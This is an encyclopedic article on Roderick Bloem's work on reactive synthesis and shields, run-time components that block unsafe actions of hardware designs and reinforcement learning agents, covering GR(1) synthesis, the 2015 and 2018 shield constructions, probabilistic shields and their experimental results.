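# Roderick Bloem on shielding and formal methods for safe reinforcement learning

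## Roderick Bloem, reactive synthesis and the first shields

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. The agent picks an action, observes the result and receives a numerical reward. Over many rounds it arrives at a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as possible. The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model with states, actions and probabilities of moving from one state to the next. AlphaGo, the program famous for playing the board game Go, used this method, and engineers have since applied it to driving, manufacturing and healthcare. The method does not guarantee safety. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) write in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this is mainly because an agent has to explore to learn what its actions do, and may do harm while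 exploring. Penalizing unsafe actions helps, but the agent may still pick one even after training.

A shield is a small component that blocks or replaces a system's unsafe outputs at run time and otherwise leaves the system alone. It is computed in advance from a precise statement of what must never happen. Roderick Bloem and three colleagues introduced shields in 2015 for computer hardware, and the idea was applied to learning agents only later. Shields came out of years of work on a more ambitious goal, automatically constructing whole systems from logical descriptions.

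Bloem is a computer scientist from the Netherlands. He studied at Leiden University, completed a PhD at the University of Colorado Boulder in 2001, joined Graz University of Technology in Austria in 2002 and became a full professor there in 2008. He told Könighofer (2024), in *On the Future of Reactive Synthesis and Why Academia is like Sports*, that his field is mainly computer-aided verification, which uses algorithms to prove that hardware and software behave as they should. His group began with model checking, which checks whether a finished design satisfies a logical property, and moved on to system repair, synthesis and, more recently, safe AI and chip security. His TU Graz staff page, *Roderick Bloem*, lists over 100 papers and the co-editorship of the *Handbook of Model Checking*.

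### Specifications and games

A specification states precisely, usually in logic, which behaviours of a system are permissible. Systems such as bus controllers and traffic lights run without end, so a "behaviour" is an infinite sequence of inputs and outputs. These sequences are usually described in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not": G for "always", F for "eventually", X for "in the next step" and U for "until". For instance, the formula G(¬ready → X ¬start) means that whenever the ready signal is low, nothing may start in the next step.

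That formula is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. Formally, any sequence that violates a safety property has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the property. A liveness property, such as "every request eventually gets an answer", can still be satisfied after any finite beginning. A component that intervenes at run time needs a definite moment at which to step in, and only safety properties provide one.

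Reactive synthesis is the automatic construction of a continuously running system from its specification. Alonzo Church posed the problem in 1962. It is hard because the system controls only its outputs but must meet the specification for every possible sequence of inputs from its environment. Researchers therefore treat synthesis as a two-player game. In each round, the environment chooses an input and the system responds with an output. A strategy that wins for the system whatever the environment does is the required program.

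In a safety game, the system wins if play never leaves a given set of safe states. The winning region contains the states from which the system can guarantee this, whatever the environment does. Könighofer and colleagues describe how to compute it by working backwards from the unsafe states. The algorithm marks these as dangerous, then repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can force play into a dangerous state, until there are no more to add. The remaining states form the winning region. The computation takes time linear in the size of the game graph. A safe state can lie outside the winning region, because the environment may be able to force play into an unsafe state several moves later.

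### GR(1) and the bus arbiter

Synthesis from full LTL can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The classical method translates the formula into an automaton and then makes that automaton deterministic, and each step can increase the size exponentially. No method can do better in the worst case, and many practitioners gave up on synthesis for that reason.

Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, which appeared in a journal in 2012, got around the obstacle by restricting what a user may write. Among the co-authors was Amir Pnueli, who had brought temporal logic into computer science in the 1970s. Their specifications, called GR(1) for "generalized reactivity of rank 1", have at their core the form

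$$(\mathsf{GF}\,p_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \mathsf{GF}\,p_m) \rightarrow (\mathsf{GF}\,q_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \mathsf{GF}\,q_n)$$

Each *p* and *q* is a plain condition on the current signals, and GF means "again and again, forever". The left side lists assumptions about the environment, and the right side lists what the system must guarantee if those assumptions hold. Either side may also include starting conditions and rules about single steps. The paper's small example is a lift. The environment presses buttons, and the assumption is that a call stays active until the lift reaches that floor. The lift moves at most one floor at a time, may go up only if some button is active, and must eventually serve every call.

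Synthesis takes less computation because the user supplies the pieces as deterministic automata, which makes both of the computationally demanding translations unnecessary. Solving the remaining game takes on the order of *mnN*² symbolic steps, where *N* is the number of states and each symbolic step handles a whole set of states at once. In the winning strategy, the system works towards *q*₁, then *q*₂, and so on through the list repeatedly, unless it can keep the play forever in a region where one of the assumptions fails, in which case it does not have to reach them. *N* can still be very large because combining the automata multiplies their state counts, and some LTL properties do not fit the form.

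Bloem and colleagues tested synthesis on a real piece of industrial hardware, the arbiter for one of the buses in ARM's Advanced Microcontroller Bus Architecture (AMBA). Up to 16 "master" devices, such as processor cores, share this bus, and the arbiter decides which one can use it. The specification had four assumptions and eleven guarantees, including that no device that keeps requesting the bus should wait forever. Synthesis took a few seconds for two masters, about an hour and a half for ten and 21 hours for twelve. The synthesized circuits were correct by construction, but the one for ten masters was about a hundred times larger than its hand-written counterpart, whose size barely changes with the number of masters. This was partly due to the technique used, and *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* (2016) later reported an efficient synthesis of the same case study.

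Writing the specification was a separate problem that faster algorithms did not solve. ARM's standard left many aspects of the arbiter open, and each gap could lead to long discussions about what the hardware should do. The team had to invent extra signals before they could express the rules in logic, and ARM's helpdesk found errors in a preliminary version. Mistakes usually showed up quickly, because either no system could satisfy the specification or the resulting circuit behaved nonsensically, but finding their cause was "not at all easy". The finished specification was short and readable, and Bloem and colleagues thought it easier to understand than a manual implementation. Still, synthesis needs a description of everything the system should do, and by 2015 Bloem was writing that writing that description can be as hard as building the system, a view he still held in 2024.

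### The 2015 shield

In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) proposed synthesizing only a shield from a few critical properties, rather than the whole design. Engineers can build the complex design by any method. The shield monitors the design's inputs and outputs and corrects the outputs where necessary. The design can be too large for model checking, or a third-party component whose vendor has not released the source code. A regulator could certify the shield without certifying the design.

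The shield must meet two requirements. *Correctness* means that the shield and any possible design together satisfy the critical properties. *Minimum interference* means that the shield changes an output only when a violation has become unavoidable, and then as little as possible. Without the second requirement, the task would be trivial, since a traffic-light shield could show red in all directions forever. Earlier run-time enforcement methods halted the program at a violation or delayed its actions until they were known to be harmless. Neither approach works in hardware, because a circuit must produce an output in every clock cycle.

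To make "as little as possible" precise, the paper introduces the *k*-stabilizing shield. After the design commits a violation, the shield may depart from the design's outputs for at most *k* consecutive steps, including the step of the violation. If a second violation occurs during this recovery period, the shield permanently enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the properties but no longer minimizes its deviations from the design. This approach relies on violations being rare. A 1-stabilizing shield departs from the design only in the step of the violation, so a second violation cannot occur during recovery.

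The running example is a controller for the crossing of a highway and a farm road. Write *gr* for green on the highway and red on the farm road, *rg* for the reverse, and so on. The shield must enforce three properties:

1. The output *gg* never occurs.
2. When an emergency vehicle approaches, the output is *rr*.
3. The lights never switch between *gr* and *rg* without passing through *rr*.

The first two need no memory, and a shield that enforces only those two needs three logic gates. The third depends on what the lights showed a moment ago. Bloem and colleagues represent all three as one automaton, with a state each for "highway green", "farm road green" and "both red", and an error state for everything forbidden.

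Suppose the farm road has green and the design outputs *gg*. The shield can replace this with either of two legal outputs, *rg* or *rr*. The design's next output is harder to judge. If *gg* stood in for *rg*, a following *gr* would be a new violation, but if it stood in for *rr*, the same *gr* would be fine. The construction handles this with an approach the paper calls "innocent until proved guilty". It treats the wrong output as a stand-in for one of the allowed ones, tracks every state that an allowed output would have led to, and narrows this set as further outputs arrive. It counts a new violation only if an output is wrong from every state in the set.

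Turning the problem into a safety game takes five steps:

1. Build a monitor for violations. Treat the critical properties as a safety game and compute the winning region. An output that would leave this region is a violation, even if the error state is still some steps off, since by then the shield might be unable to prevent it. The monitor also holds the set of states the design could be in and a counter for the recovery period.
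2. Build a monitor for any properties that the design is already known to satisfy. This gives the shield more freedom, but it is optional, and none of the experiments used it.
3. Build a two-state monitor that records whether the shield's last output differed from the design's.
4. Combine the monitors with the properties into one game. A state is safe if the shield's outputs so far obey the properties and the shield has differed from the design only during recovery.
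5. Solve the game. A winning strategy is the shield. If there is none, raise *k* by one and start again.

In this game, the opponent chooses both the external inputs and the design's outputs. The shield must work with any design, so the method doesn't depend on a design's internals and could later be used for neural networks as well as circuits.

### What the shields did

The tool found a 1-stabilizing shield for the traffic light in a fraction of a second. After optimization, the circuit had 5 latches (one-bit memory cells) and 41 gates. Bloem and colleagues attached it to a controller in which they had planted two bugs of a kind that tests easily miss. The first makes the lights jump straight from *rg* to *gr* if the last car leaves the farm road at a certain moment. In their trace this happens at step 7, and the shield outputs *rr* instead. At step 8 the controller repeats *gr*, which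 is legal after *rr*, so the shield lets it through. The shield could also have legally held the lights at *rg* for step 7, but then it would have had to correct the controller's *gr* again at step 8. The second bug appears at step 12, when an emergency vehicle approaches and the controller turns only the highway light red. The shield changes *rg* to *rr*, the only output the properties permit there.

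An AMBA example shows that a shield can enforce a property throughout and still leave the bus idle. The property was that no new access may start during a locked burst of four transfers. A planted bug made the arbiter miscount and start the next burst one step early. The shield suppressed the illegal start, but the arbiter continued as if the burst were under way and started nothing else until four more transfers had gone by.

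A shield can do more damage to properties outside its specification. *Shield synthesis* (Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2017), an extended journal version co-authored by Bloem, describes an arbiter that repeatedly grants two resources, always both at once. A shield that must prevent double grants may correct each one to "resource 2 only", so that resource 1 is never granted. Each correction is minimal, but together they violate a liveness property that the design satisfied. The paper's fix is a game that takes the liveness properties into account, but this game takes more computation to solve, and the properties must have been written down.

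The main test of speed used growing sets of guarantees from the AMBA specification, on an ordinary laptop processor with a limit of one hour:

| AMBA guarantees enforced | States | Smallest *k* | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1, 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 12 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 8 | 2 | 7.8 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 15 | 2 | 65 |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 18 | 2 | 242 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 17 | not found | over 3,600 |
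| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 12 | not found | over 3,600 |
| 1, 3, 4, 5 | 23 | not found | over 3,600 |

In theory, the running time is exponential in the number of states of the enforced properties, and every added property multiplies that number. The running time does not depend on the size of the design. Bloem and colleagues attributed the three time-outs to the growing number of states and signals, and argued that this should not matter in practice because critical properties are usually few and simple. The exponential bound is also a worst case. In a separate test on common LTL patterns, one property with 259 states took 34 seconds, while another with 18 states took 377 seconds and produced a circuit of 13,140 gates. According to the 2017 paper, the difference comes from how many states the monitor must track after an error.

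Size does not explain the time-outs well either, since one of the failed sets has only 12 states and the tool solved two sets with more. The appendix to the 2015 paper points to another cause, which is that for some properties no *k* is large enough. For example, a system may have to choose one of two modes at the start and stay in it forever. If its first output is invalid, the shield has to pick a mode, and if the design then continues in the other, the shield must overrule it forever. A search that keeps raising *k* cannot detect that no *k* will work.

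Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues found the same problem in a drone mission in *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (2019), work first presented in 2016 and without Bloem as an author. Once a shield had ordered the drone out of a restricted zone, the planner could keep issuing waypoints for a position the drone no longer held, and the shield might have to correct them indefinitely. Their *admissible* shield guarantees the fastest possible recovery where recovery can be guaranteed, and elsewhere chooses the correction that allows the fastest recovery if the system cooperates. In 2017, Könighofer and colleagues returned to the three AMBA sets, showed that no *k*-stabilizing shield exists for any of them, and computed admissible shields in 45, 98 and 432 seconds.

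## The 2018 paper on shields for reinforcement learning

A shield that works with any circuit design, however opaque, should also work with a learning agent. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) turned this idea into a method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. Bloem and Bettina Könighofer worked in Graz, and their four co-authors at the University of Texas at Austin and the University of Bremen. The paper first appeared as a preprint, and a revised version followed in 2018 at AAAI, a major artificial intelligence conference.

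The agent should learn the best policy it can while obeying a safety specification throughout training and later use. Engineers of a self-driving car can write rules that it must never run a red light or exceed the speed limit, and a shield can enforce them. It is harder to express in logic how to reach the destination quickly while driving smoothly, so they leave that to the learner.

### Why the shield now needs a model

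The hardware shield needed no model of its environment because the properties it enforced concerned signals, and it could set the outputs itself. Safety rules for a learning agent usually concern the consequences of its actions. For example, a shield can change a car's steering command but cannot directly change the car's position. Without a model that limits what the environment might do, no action would count as safe.

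Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car has to start slowing down long before the edge, and working out when requires some knowledge of how cars move. The designer supplies that knowledge as an abstraction, a simplified model of the environment that keeps what matters for safety and allows every behaviour the real environment can show.

Formally, an observer function attaches a label to each state of the MDP, such as "between 3 and 4 litres in the tank". The abstraction is a finite automaton that reads one action and one label at a time. The only requirement is that nothing the real environment can do drives the automaton into its error state. It may also permit sequences that never occur in reality. It contains no probabilities or rewards, and it can be finite even when the MDP has infinitely many states. The work needed to compute a shield depends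 on the sizes of the abstraction and the specification, so features of the environment that are irrelevant to safety do not add to the work.

Unlike the *k*-stabilizing shield, the 2018 construction has no recovery period, because after each action the learning agent observes the resulting state and chooses its next action from there, even if the shield replaced the last one.

### The construction

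The shield comes from a safety game between the environment, which chooses the next label, and the system, which chooses the next action:

1. Translate the specification into an automaton with states *Q*, of which the set *F* is safe.
2. Combine it with the abstraction, which has states *Q*ₘ and safe states *F*ₘ. Each state of the game is a pair, one state from each automaton, and both automata move at every step.
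3. Mark a pair as safe if the specification is intact or if the environment has already done something that the abstraction rules out:

$$F^g = (F \times Q_M)\ \cup\ (Q \times (Q_M \setminus F_M))$$

4. Compute the winning region *W*, working backwards from the unsafe pairs as before.
5. In game state *g*, after label *ℓ*, allow exactly the actions that lead back into the winning region:

$$\text{allowed}(g,\ell) = \{\,a \mid \delta(g,\ell,a) \in W\,\}$$

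Here *δ* is the function that gives the next state of the game. The rule in step 5 checks only one move ahead, so applying it while the agent runs takes little computation. Checking one move is enough because the game solver has already accounted for later moves.

### The water tank

The paper's running example is a hot-water tank with a heater. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in some unknown way, and the agent has to learn to keep it low. The tank holds 100 litres. An open inlet valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and a closed one lets in nothing. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. In linear temporal logic:

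$$
\begin{aligned}
&\mathsf{G}(level > 0) \wedge \mathsf{G}(level < 100)\\
&\wedge \mathsf{G}((open \wedge \mathsf{X}\,close) \rightarrow \mathsf{XX}\,close \wedge \mathsf{XXX}\,close)\\
&\wedge \mathsf{G}((close \wedge \mathsf{X}\,open) \rightarrow \mathsf{XX}\,open \wedge \mathsf{XXX}\,open)
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line means that if the valve is open now and closed one second later, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that. The third line is the same rule for opening.

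The specification automaton has six states, which record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been that way for one second, two seconds or longer. The abstraction has 100 states, one for each litre of water, which makes 600 pairs. One extra state represents all violations of the specification and another represents all departures from the abstraction, giving the 602 game states that Alshiekh and colleagues report.

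If the agent opens the valve, it must leave it open for three seconds. In the worst case, 2 litres flow in every second and none flow out, so the level rises by 6 litres. The automaton treats any level above 99 litres as an overflow. From 93 litres the level can reach 99, which is still acceptable, but from 94 it can reach 100. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres.

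The lower limit works the same way. The lowest level the automaton accepts is 1 litre, and a closed valve must stay closed for three seconds, during which up to 3 litres can drain away. The shield therefore keeps the inlet open until the level reaches 4 litres. If the agent closed the valve with between 3 and 4 litres in the tank, the level could fall below 1 litre in the third second, and the agent could not reopen the valve in time without breaking the three-second rule. The level might well stay high enough, since the outflow could be zero the whole time, but the shield blocks the action because this isn't guaranteed. A simpler monitor that only checked for levels near 0 or 100 litres would react too late.

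### Pre-shields and post-shields

The preprint describes two places to put the shield. A pre-shield, which Alshiekh and colleagues called "preemptive", acts before the agent decides and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. For the agent, this is the same as learning in an MDP without the unsafe actions. A post-shield, or "post-posed" shield, lets the agent choose freely, then passes on the choice if it is safe and substitutes a safe action if it is not. It also works on a trained agent that follows a fixed policy, and that agent needs no information about the shield. The AAAI version describes only the post-shield.

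A post-shield that always substitutes the same action may interfere with the agent more than necessary. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the agent submit a ranking of several actions. The shield executes the highest-ranked safe action, and chooses another action only if all the ranked ones are unsafe. A ranking also speeds up learning, because the agent can update its estimates for several actions after a single step.

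When the shield replaces an action, the agent updates its estimate for the action that was actually carried out. It is less obvious what it should conclude about the action it wanted. The paper offers two options:

- **Punishment.** The agent records a negative reward for the rejected action and so learns that it is unsafe, without ever having carried it out.
- **The same reward.** The agent gives the rejected action the reward that the substitute earned.

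Under both options the shield must stay on after training. Punishment makes unsafe choices less likely but doesn't guarantee that the final policy contains none. Under the second option the agent never has to learn to avoid them. If it keeps choosing to open the tank's valve at 95 litres and the shield keeps the valve closed, the agent will attribute the good results of "close" to "open", and without the shield its policy would risk flooding the tank. Training behind a pre-shield causes a similar problem, since the agent never tries the blocked actions and so can't learn from experience to avoid them.

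Later work has not settled which reward is best. Könighofer and colleagues advise tying the reward to the action that the shield chose, because a post-shield otherwise disrupts the link between actions and their results. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) compared four schemes on two control problems, balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a small quadcopter, and found that adding a penalty improved training. But in one of the 2018 grid worlds, agents trained with penalties ended up with a worse path. The best reward probably depends on the task and the learning algorithm, since some algorithms are designed to learn only from actions that their current policy chose.

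The choice between the two kinds of shield is now mostly practical. Pranger and Könighofer explain in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that a pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of permitted actions, while a post-shield works with any algorithm but may bias what the agent learns. In the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, every method tested was safe, and replacing unsafe actions performed best on average over five algorithms, ahead of restricting the choice in advance.

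### What the proofs establish

Alshiekh and colleagues prove three results, each under its own condition: the shield is correct, it interferes as little as possible, and learning still converges.

The shield tracks the state of the specification and the state of the abstraction, and permits only actions that keep this pair in the winning region. Every pair in that region has at least one such action for every possible label. A pair in the region can contain a violated specification only if the abstraction has already failed, so the specification holds as long as the starting state is in the winning region and the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. The correctness proof assumes nothing about the agent, which may be untrained or badly trained.

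The condition on the environment comes from step 3 of the construction, which counts a state as won for the system if the environment has departed from the abstraction. Alshiekh and colleagues merge these states into a "paradise state", from which the system wins whatever happens next. They need this convention because the system should only have to win against environments that fit the model. Without it, the environment could win the game by doing something physically impossible, and there might be no shield.

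Under this convention, every action in the paradise state leads back to a winning state, so the shield allows every action. If the tank sprang a leak and lost 5 litres in one second, the abstraction would enter its error state and the guarantee would lapse altogether. From then on, the shield would let the agent open the valve at 99 litres. The shield does detect when this happens, and later researchers have used such signals. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) criticize static shields for failing to adapt when assumptions about the environment break, and propose detecting the violation and repairing the specification while the system runs.

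**Minimal interference.** The proof shows that the shield blocks an action only when it has to. When it blocks one, the environment has a strategy in the game that forces a violation using only behaviour the abstraction permits. Alshiekh and colleagues then construct a second MDP that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, and in which every permitted next step has a positive probability. Because a safety property is violated in finitely many steps, the forced violation also has a positive probability in this MDP, whatever the agent does afterwards. The shield cannot distinguish this MDP from the real one, so it has to block the action.

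The shield therefore interferes as little as the abstraction allows, which may be more than the real environment requires. If the outflow of the real tank never fell below half a litre a second, the level could rise by at most 4.5 litres in three seconds, and opening the valve at 94 would be harmless. A shield built on the original figures would still forbid it. Within the assumed model, though, the shield is both safe and as permissive as possible. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that this combination is unattainable in general for shields that accept some risk.

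**Convergence.** The shield and the environment together form another MDP, so any algorithm that converges to an optimal policy on ordinary MDPs also converges with a shield in place. The policy it finds is the best one available under the shield, which may earn less than the best unsafe policy. The argument needs two things:

- The shield's way of replacing actions must not change over time. It may pick substitutes at random, and the probabilities may depend on the current state and on the agent's ranking, but they have to stay fixed. Otherwise the agent would be learning in an environment whose rules kept shifting.
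- The agent must be able to see the state of the shield as well as that of the environment. At 50 litres, closing the valve is allowed if it has been open for three seconds and forbidden if it has been open for one. An agent that saw only the water level could not tell the two cases apart.

The claim that an agent need not know about its shield holds for safety and for agents that have stopped learning, but the convergence proof depends on the second requirement. That requirement is unnecessary in simple cases, where the specification concerns only the current label and that label also determines the state of the abstraction. The convergence result is of limited use for deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, because its algorithms generally have no convergence guarantee even without a shield.

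### The experiments, then and now

The preprint reports experiments in four domains, one of which consists of two grid worlds. Most of the learners used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. Others used SARSA, a closely related method, or a deep Q-network, which makes the same kind of estimate with a neural network.

| Task | Learner | Time to compute the shield | Result with the shield |
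|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 grid with walls and bombs | Q-learning | 2 seconds | no negative rewards, faster learning |
| 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | Q-learning | 0.6 seconds | no negative rewards; one of four set-ups found the best path |
| Driving around a block | deep Q-network | 2 seconds | no crashes, faster learning |
| Seaquest | deep Q-network | not reported | no violations, score unchanged |
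| Water tank | Q-learning and SARSA | under 1 second | same optimal policy, reached sooner |

In the grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a set order without hitting a wall or the opponent. In the smaller grid, it also had to avoid staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. An unshielded agent that received a large penalty for unsafe actions never reached the top reward in that grid. In the larger grid, the agent found the best path only when it ranked three actions and received no penalties for rejected ones.

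The driving task took place in a square of 480 by 480 pixels. The shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The unshielded car was still crashing when the simulation ended.

Seaquest is an Atari game in which a submarine collects divers. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and stopped it from surfacing with plenty of oxygen and no divers on board. The agent learned only from images of the screen, but the shield read the depth, oxygen and number of divers directly from the simulator. A real vehicle would need reliable sensors to get this information. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, used the same game with similar rules and an agent that learned its own model of the environment. Their method had a low rate of violations, while the 2018 shield had none, but it did not need a hand-made abstraction. An agent without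 any safety mechanism also rarely broke these rules, since following them is largely part of playing well.

For the AAAI version, Alshiekh and colleagues replaced Seaquest, the only task where the shield had brought no gain, with a small Pac-Man maze. They computed the shield for the maze in under seven seconds, and the agent cleared the maze from the first episode on. In the preprint, they had concluded that shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones and usually learned better. With Seaquest gone, they reported in the published paper that learning improved in every scenario. All the gains came from small simulations, and they don't state in either version how many runs each learning curve averages. These experiments are now mainly of historical interest as evidence that shields help learning.

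In a better-documented demonstration from 2025, Könighofer and colleagues placed two drones in a grid world with buildings. The agent controlled the first drone and had to deliver a package, and the shield was based on a model in which the second drone actively tried to collide with the first. The agent received a reward for reaching the goal, a penalty for collisions and a small penalty for each step. It learned with proximal policy optimization, a widely used deep learning algorithm, in a version that accepts a pre-shield's list of safe actions. Averaged over five runs, the shielded agent never violated safety and converged in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and ended up with a similar reward.

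Könighofer and colleagues attribute the difference to the shield, which handled the hard part of the task, avoiding the second drone. The unshielded agent therefore had to learn from collisions what the designers had given the shielded agent in advance. The shielded agent's advantage was even larger in a similar test by Pranger and Könighofer, also averaged over five runs. The agent had to reach a goal without being caught by an adversary, and without a shield it never learned to avoid the adversary effectively.

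Könighofer and colleagues caution that a shield can also slow an agent's learning, because visiting unsafe states can help it generalize, and that a restrictive shield may keep it from finding the best policy. Krasowski and colleagues consider the 2018 method suitable only for small discrete state spaces. Pranger and Könighofer report that their current software, which lists every state of the model individually, still restricts shielding to small state spaces.

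## Shields for chance, time and unknown environments

An absolute shield requires every situation to have at least one action that is safe whatever happens next, and often there is none. For example, another aircraft could behave erratically and hit a delivery drone, and sensors and motors occasionally fail. If the designer leaves such events out of the model, the guarantee does not cover them, but if the model allows them at every step, the winning region may be empty, so no shield exists. In their 2025 article, Könighofer and colleagues recommend giving these events probabilities and keeping the chance of harm low.

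Their example is a drone flying past buildings in a south-west wind. In one cell, flying north normally takes the drone to a free cell, but a gust pushes it into a building. Flying east takes it into a building with or without a gust. In a safety game the wind is an opponent that can always blow, so both moves count as unsafe, and the danger spreads to cells up to three steps away. If a gust comes only one time in twenty, flying north is safe 95% of the time and flying east never is, but an absolute shield cannot take that difference into account.

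### Measuring risk and setting a limit

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020), which Bloem co-authored and which first appeared as a preprint in 2018, introduced a shield based on an MDP with known probabilities. For each action, an algorithm computes the probability of harm within the next *h* steps if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards.

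Write *r*ₕ(*s*) for the lowest achievable risk from state *s* with *h* steps to go. It is 1 if *s* is unsafe, and 0 if *s* is safe and no steps remain. In all other cases:

$$
r_h(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\;r_{h-1}(s'),\qquad r_h(s)=\min_a\, r_h(s,a)
$$

The first equation averages the risk over the states that action *a* may lead to, and the second picks the safest action. As in a safety game, the algorithm works backwards from the unsafe states, but it gives each state a number instead of marking it safe or dangerous. Computation time grows linearly with the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon *h*.

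The horizon has to be finite because even a very unlikely accident becomes almost certain over unlimited time. Jansen and colleagues found that the long-run probability of a violation was often 1 in their examples, which makes all actions look equally bad. Errors in the model also add up over longer horizons. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting the horizon to the mission's length, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes.

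The 2025 article blocks an action if its risk exceeds a fixed threshold ε. The 2020 paper instead compares each action with the safest one available, and allows action *a* only if

$$
\delta\cdot r_h(s,a)\;\le\; r_h(s)
$$

where δ lies between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and at δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. Suppose δ is 0.5, so that an action may carry up to twice the lowest risk. If the safest action has a 1% risk, the limit is 2%, and if the safest action has a 30% risk, the limit is 60%. A fixed ε of 5% would allow more in the first situation and nothing at all in the second, where the designer has to provide a fallback such as braking, landing or taking the safest action. The relative rule never runs out of actions, but it has an odd consequence when a risk-free action exists. Twice zero is still zero, so the shield then allows no risk at all. Heck and colleagues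 observed this in their 2026 experiments, where a risk-free policy always existed and the 2020 rule acted just like an absolute shield for every value of δ.

### Pac-Man, a warehouse and a windy grid

Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They observed the ghosts in small mazes and counted how often a ghost took each turn, given roughly where the player was (near or far, north or south). They used these frequencies as the probabilities in the MDP. They left the dots out of the model because dots affect the score but not safety, which reduced the model for the classic maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹². That was still too many to analyse at once, so they used a horizon of ten steps and checked many small models of about a million states each.

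The agent earned 10 points per dot, lost a point per step, and gained or lost 500 points at the end of a game. The figures cover 300 training games:

| Maze and ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Score without / with shield | Games won without / with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7, one ghost | 10 minutes | −360 / 535 | 4% / 84% |
| 17×6, two ghosts | 18 minutes | −196 / 254 | 4% / 40% |
| 17×10, three ghosts | 1 hour | −221 / −41 | 1% / 7% |
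| 27×25, four ghosts | 5.5 hours | −129 / 340 | 0% / 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze, but with three or four ghosts the agent hardly ever won. Jansen and colleagues explain that a shield looking ten steps ahead cannot stop the ghosts from encircling the player. To save computation, they also calculated the risk from each ghost separately and combined the results as if the collisions were independent. This may have contributed to the losses, because the combined risk can be too low when the best escape from one ghost leads straight to another.

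In the warehouse test, a forklift had to deliver packages without meeting other forklifts in narrow corridors. The team shielded only the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic was heaviest. The forklift completed 16% of its runs without a shield, and 31%, 59% and 71% with two, four and eight shielded crossings. Shielding more crossings made little difference. Both tests used a simple learner with only a few input features, such as the distance to the nearest dot, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

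In a newer demonstration in the 2025 article, a drone had to deliver a package in a grid with buildings, and in each cell the wind had a 5% chance of pushing it off course. Könighofer and colleagues compared an unshielded agent with agents behind pre-shields with a horizon of 20 steps and an ε of 0, 0.03 or 0.05. A lower ε led to fewer crashes. The agents whose shields allowed some risk learned faster and received more reward than both the unshielded agent and the one whose shield allowed none.

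The rewards depended on the routes the drone took. The unshielded agent learned to take the shortest and narrowest path, close to the buildings. With an ε of 0.03 or 0.05, the drone still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them. With an ε of 0, it had to fly all the way around them, which lowered its reward. The test was small, but it shows why a designer might accept some risk even when a risk-free route exists.

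### A limit on each step does not limit the total

The shield does not guarantee that the probability of harm will stay below the threshold ε. It checks each action assuming that the agent will be as careful as possible afterwards, and it repeats the check at the next step, whatever the agent has done in the meantime.

Suppose a mission lasts four steps and the limit is 10%. At each step the agent can choose a risky action with a 6% chance of harm or an alternative with none. At the first step the risky action passes the check, because the total would be 6% if the agent took the harmless action from then on. If nothing goes wrong, the agent faces the same choice at the second step, and the risky action passes again. An agent that takes it every time has a total risk of

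$$1-0.94^4\approx 22\%$$

which is more than twice the limit. Taking the risky action twice is already too much, at 11.6%. Könighofer and colleagues give a similar example themselves, with a 10% risk per action and the same limit, and there the total reaches 34%.

Könighofer and colleagues chose this per-step rule over two alternatives. A shield could instead track the risks the agent has already taken and block the risky action once their total reaches a limit. They object that such schemes tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and that they restrict the agent because of dangers it has already survived. A shield could also forbid the risky action altogether, but in general that leads to situations where every action is blocked. Their argument about past dangers is reasonable for an agent in the middle of a mission. But a regulator who has to approve a thousand missions in advance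 needs to know the total risk, which the per-step rule does not provide.

The relative rule of 2020 would block the risky action in this example, since a harmless one is available, but it fails in other cases. Heck and colleagues describe a system in which every route ends with an unavoidable 10% risk, and the agent can take two more 10% risks first. With δ at 0.5, the shield allows both, so the total risk can rise from 10% to 27%. Jansen and colleagues had warned that a sequence of bad choices could lead to a violation with high probability. They considered a stricter shield based on the worst possible later choices, but noted that it may leave the agent with no action.

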